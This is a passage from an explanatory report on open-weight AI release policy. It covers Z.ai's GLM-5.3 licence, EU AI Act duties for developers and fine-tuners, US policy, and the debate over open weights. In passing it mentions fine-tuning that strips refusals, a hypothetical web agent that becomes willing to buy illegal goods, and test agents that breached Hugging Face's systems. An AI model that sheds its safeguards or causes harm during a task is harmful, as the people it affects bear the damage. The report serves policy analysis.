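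A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. This is a change in practice, but Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. The framework's account of the release omits GLM-5.3's zone and the test results that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

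Z.ai kept one control in the licence. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, must pass a safety review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The clause covers large cloud companies, which are probably the hosts best able to monitor their customers anyway, but not small hosts or private users. Even clear prohibitions can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that the Chinese military had used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

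### Who decides, and what if rivals release anyway?

Under the framework, developers judge their own models, although they earn money and attention from releasing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares this with two alternatives. Governments can set legal thresholds, which have authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the second option, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies how widely each model should be available. In their scheme, small teaching models would be open to everyone, research models would have controls that tighten as capability rises, and frontier models would never be downloadable.

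However, an institute's decision binds only the developers in its country. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This weakens the case for restraint by a single developer. If company A withholds its weights and company B publishes an equally capable model six weeks later, A has delayed the danger by only six weeks and may have lost customers. If both companies expect this, both may publish immediately, even if each would prefer that neither did.

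Six weeks can still be valuable if defenders use them. The argument that withholding a model makes no difference because people already have a rival's is also weaker when one model is well ahead. Z.ai could not have made that argument about GLM-5.3 in August, given its lead over Kimi K3 in exploitation.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to review regularly whether small increases in risk have added up across releases. But no developer can limit the total alone, so a common limit would need government involvement. Much depends on China, because developers there make many of the strongest open-weight models. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts think Chinese regulation may soon change. Tse and colleagues report that, so far, a Chinese national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules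 and specify prohibited uses.

### What EU law requires of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and a developer can contest the classification.

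Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Proprietary, no systemic risk | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
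| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that allows only research use doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. However, the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on particular uses if they rest on objective criteria.

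It is unclear how the GLM-5.3 licence fits these rules. A company's revenue triggers Z.ai's clause, so it looks more like a limit on scale than on dangerous uses, although Z.ai presents it as a safety measure. The question matters only if GLM-5.3 poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, because otherwise the exemptions don't apply, whatever the licence allows.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market before then, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to recall a model, though recalling an open-weight model would stop only its official distribution.

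#### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It did not change the duties in the table. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the trade group ACT, lists relief from the general-purpose rules among the group's requests that failed.

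The Omnibus mostly changes the rules for AI systems, meaning products built with models. It postpones the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, it also makes the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

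The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the developer that puts it on the market. The European Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks at computing power:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

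If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of this. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. For example, a hypothetical model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a LoRA run makes three passes through 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

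- The original training took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The LoRA run processes 20,000 × 500 × 3 = 30 million tokens.
- It takes at most about 6 × 8 billion × 30 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The fine-tuning run uses about 1/170,000 of the compute that would make the fine-tuner a provider. The run's actual compute is even lower, because LoRA skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights. The model's size cancels out of the comparison, so the result depends on the amount of training text. The fine-tuner would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

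Safety behaviour can change long before that threshold, as it did in Cao and colleagues' short LoRA runs on ordinary instruction data. Even a serious attack might stay below it. Training gpt-oss-120b cost an estimated $4.2 million, a third of which is $1.4 million, so an attacker who spent $1 million on equally efficient training would not become a provider by this measure.

Computing power is thus a poor measure of changes in safety. The Commission chose it because it is easy to check and because it wanted to spare the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. The underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly, so regulators could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as an exception. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives companies little reason to expect this, since it says they become providers specifically when they pass the one-third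 line. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the Commission can revise its guidelines without changing the law.

#### Who answers for a small change

The Commission set the one-third threshold partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change systemic risk. This suggests the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. On that reading, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to consider tampered versions in its risk assessment, and testing only the released version would not be enough.

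The general-purpose rules leave a gap for models without systemic risk. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights to run errands on the web, and the model becomes more willing to buy illegal goods. Under these rules, the original developer had no duty to evaluate such risks, and the company isn't a provider. The company may have other duties depending on the finished product's purpose, but if the product counts as high-risk, many of those duties don't apply yet.

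Someone who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

Hosted fine-tuning also raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission says that this depends on the case and that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the hosting company is the modifier, since the customer never holds the weights. The Act's definition excludes models that people use for research before placing them on the market, so a researcher who removes a model's safeguards for an experiment and doesn't release the result probably has no duties under these rules.

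### The United States

US policy has no equivalent of the EU's duties. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved. A 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, and growing White House support for American leadership in them.

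The NTIA's "not yet" applied to the models of 2024, so it is weak support for leaving today's models unrestricted. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with proprietary ones.

Congress has paid more attention to where the models come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider the practice a security risk and want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

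These proposals might reduce American dependence on Chinese developers. They would do little to prevent tampering, since criminals could still download the Chinese models, and anyone could remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

### The arguments for and against open release

Supporters of openness argue that it lets many more people look for faults. Tse and colleagues write that outsiders can check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools attackers would use. Toh and Jain agree that this is a real benefit, but reply that people often end up using modified versions of the model outsiders examined, and nobody has to evaluate those versions first. They would instead give auditors special access to frontier models, though the public would then learn only what the auditors were free to publish.

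The two sides disagree most sharply about defence. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its systems were breached supports this view, because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could still be right even though OpenAI sells proprietary models and its own test agents caused the Hugging Face breach.

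*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated. It cites the joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target. But GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 on Z.ai's version of the same benchmark, so the older result is weak evidence about the newer model. Cornelißen responds to the alarm by arguing that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a proprietary model. This is true of attackers whose requests get past a provider's filters. Cornelißen accepts that a self-hosted model has no provider to block the others, which is what worries people like Brockman.

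Competition is another argument for open weights. The DeepLearning.AI article argues that "all users benefit from AI labs seeking to outdo each other", especially when the labs publish their weights. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also counter the concentration of AI in a few rich firms and let poorer countries adapt models to their own needs. Toh and Jain want to keep these benefits for less capable models, but say they are "no reason for a frontier system to be downloadable by anyone". Under their proposal, anyone who needs the most capable models would depend on a few companies and on whichever body decides who may use them.

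The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that it can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues write that "waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could be a costly mistake", because a dangerous model might be public before anyone recognised the danger. They would let developers publish weights only if the developers have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues also accept that release is irreversible, but cite Bengio and colleagues' view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

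Both positions allow some models to be released and others withheld, so much of the dispute is about whether developers must show that a release is safe or critics must show that it is harmful. Current methods may not be good enough to show safety, because no test can rule out every dangerous modification. Showing harm requires evidence about private use that nobody collects.
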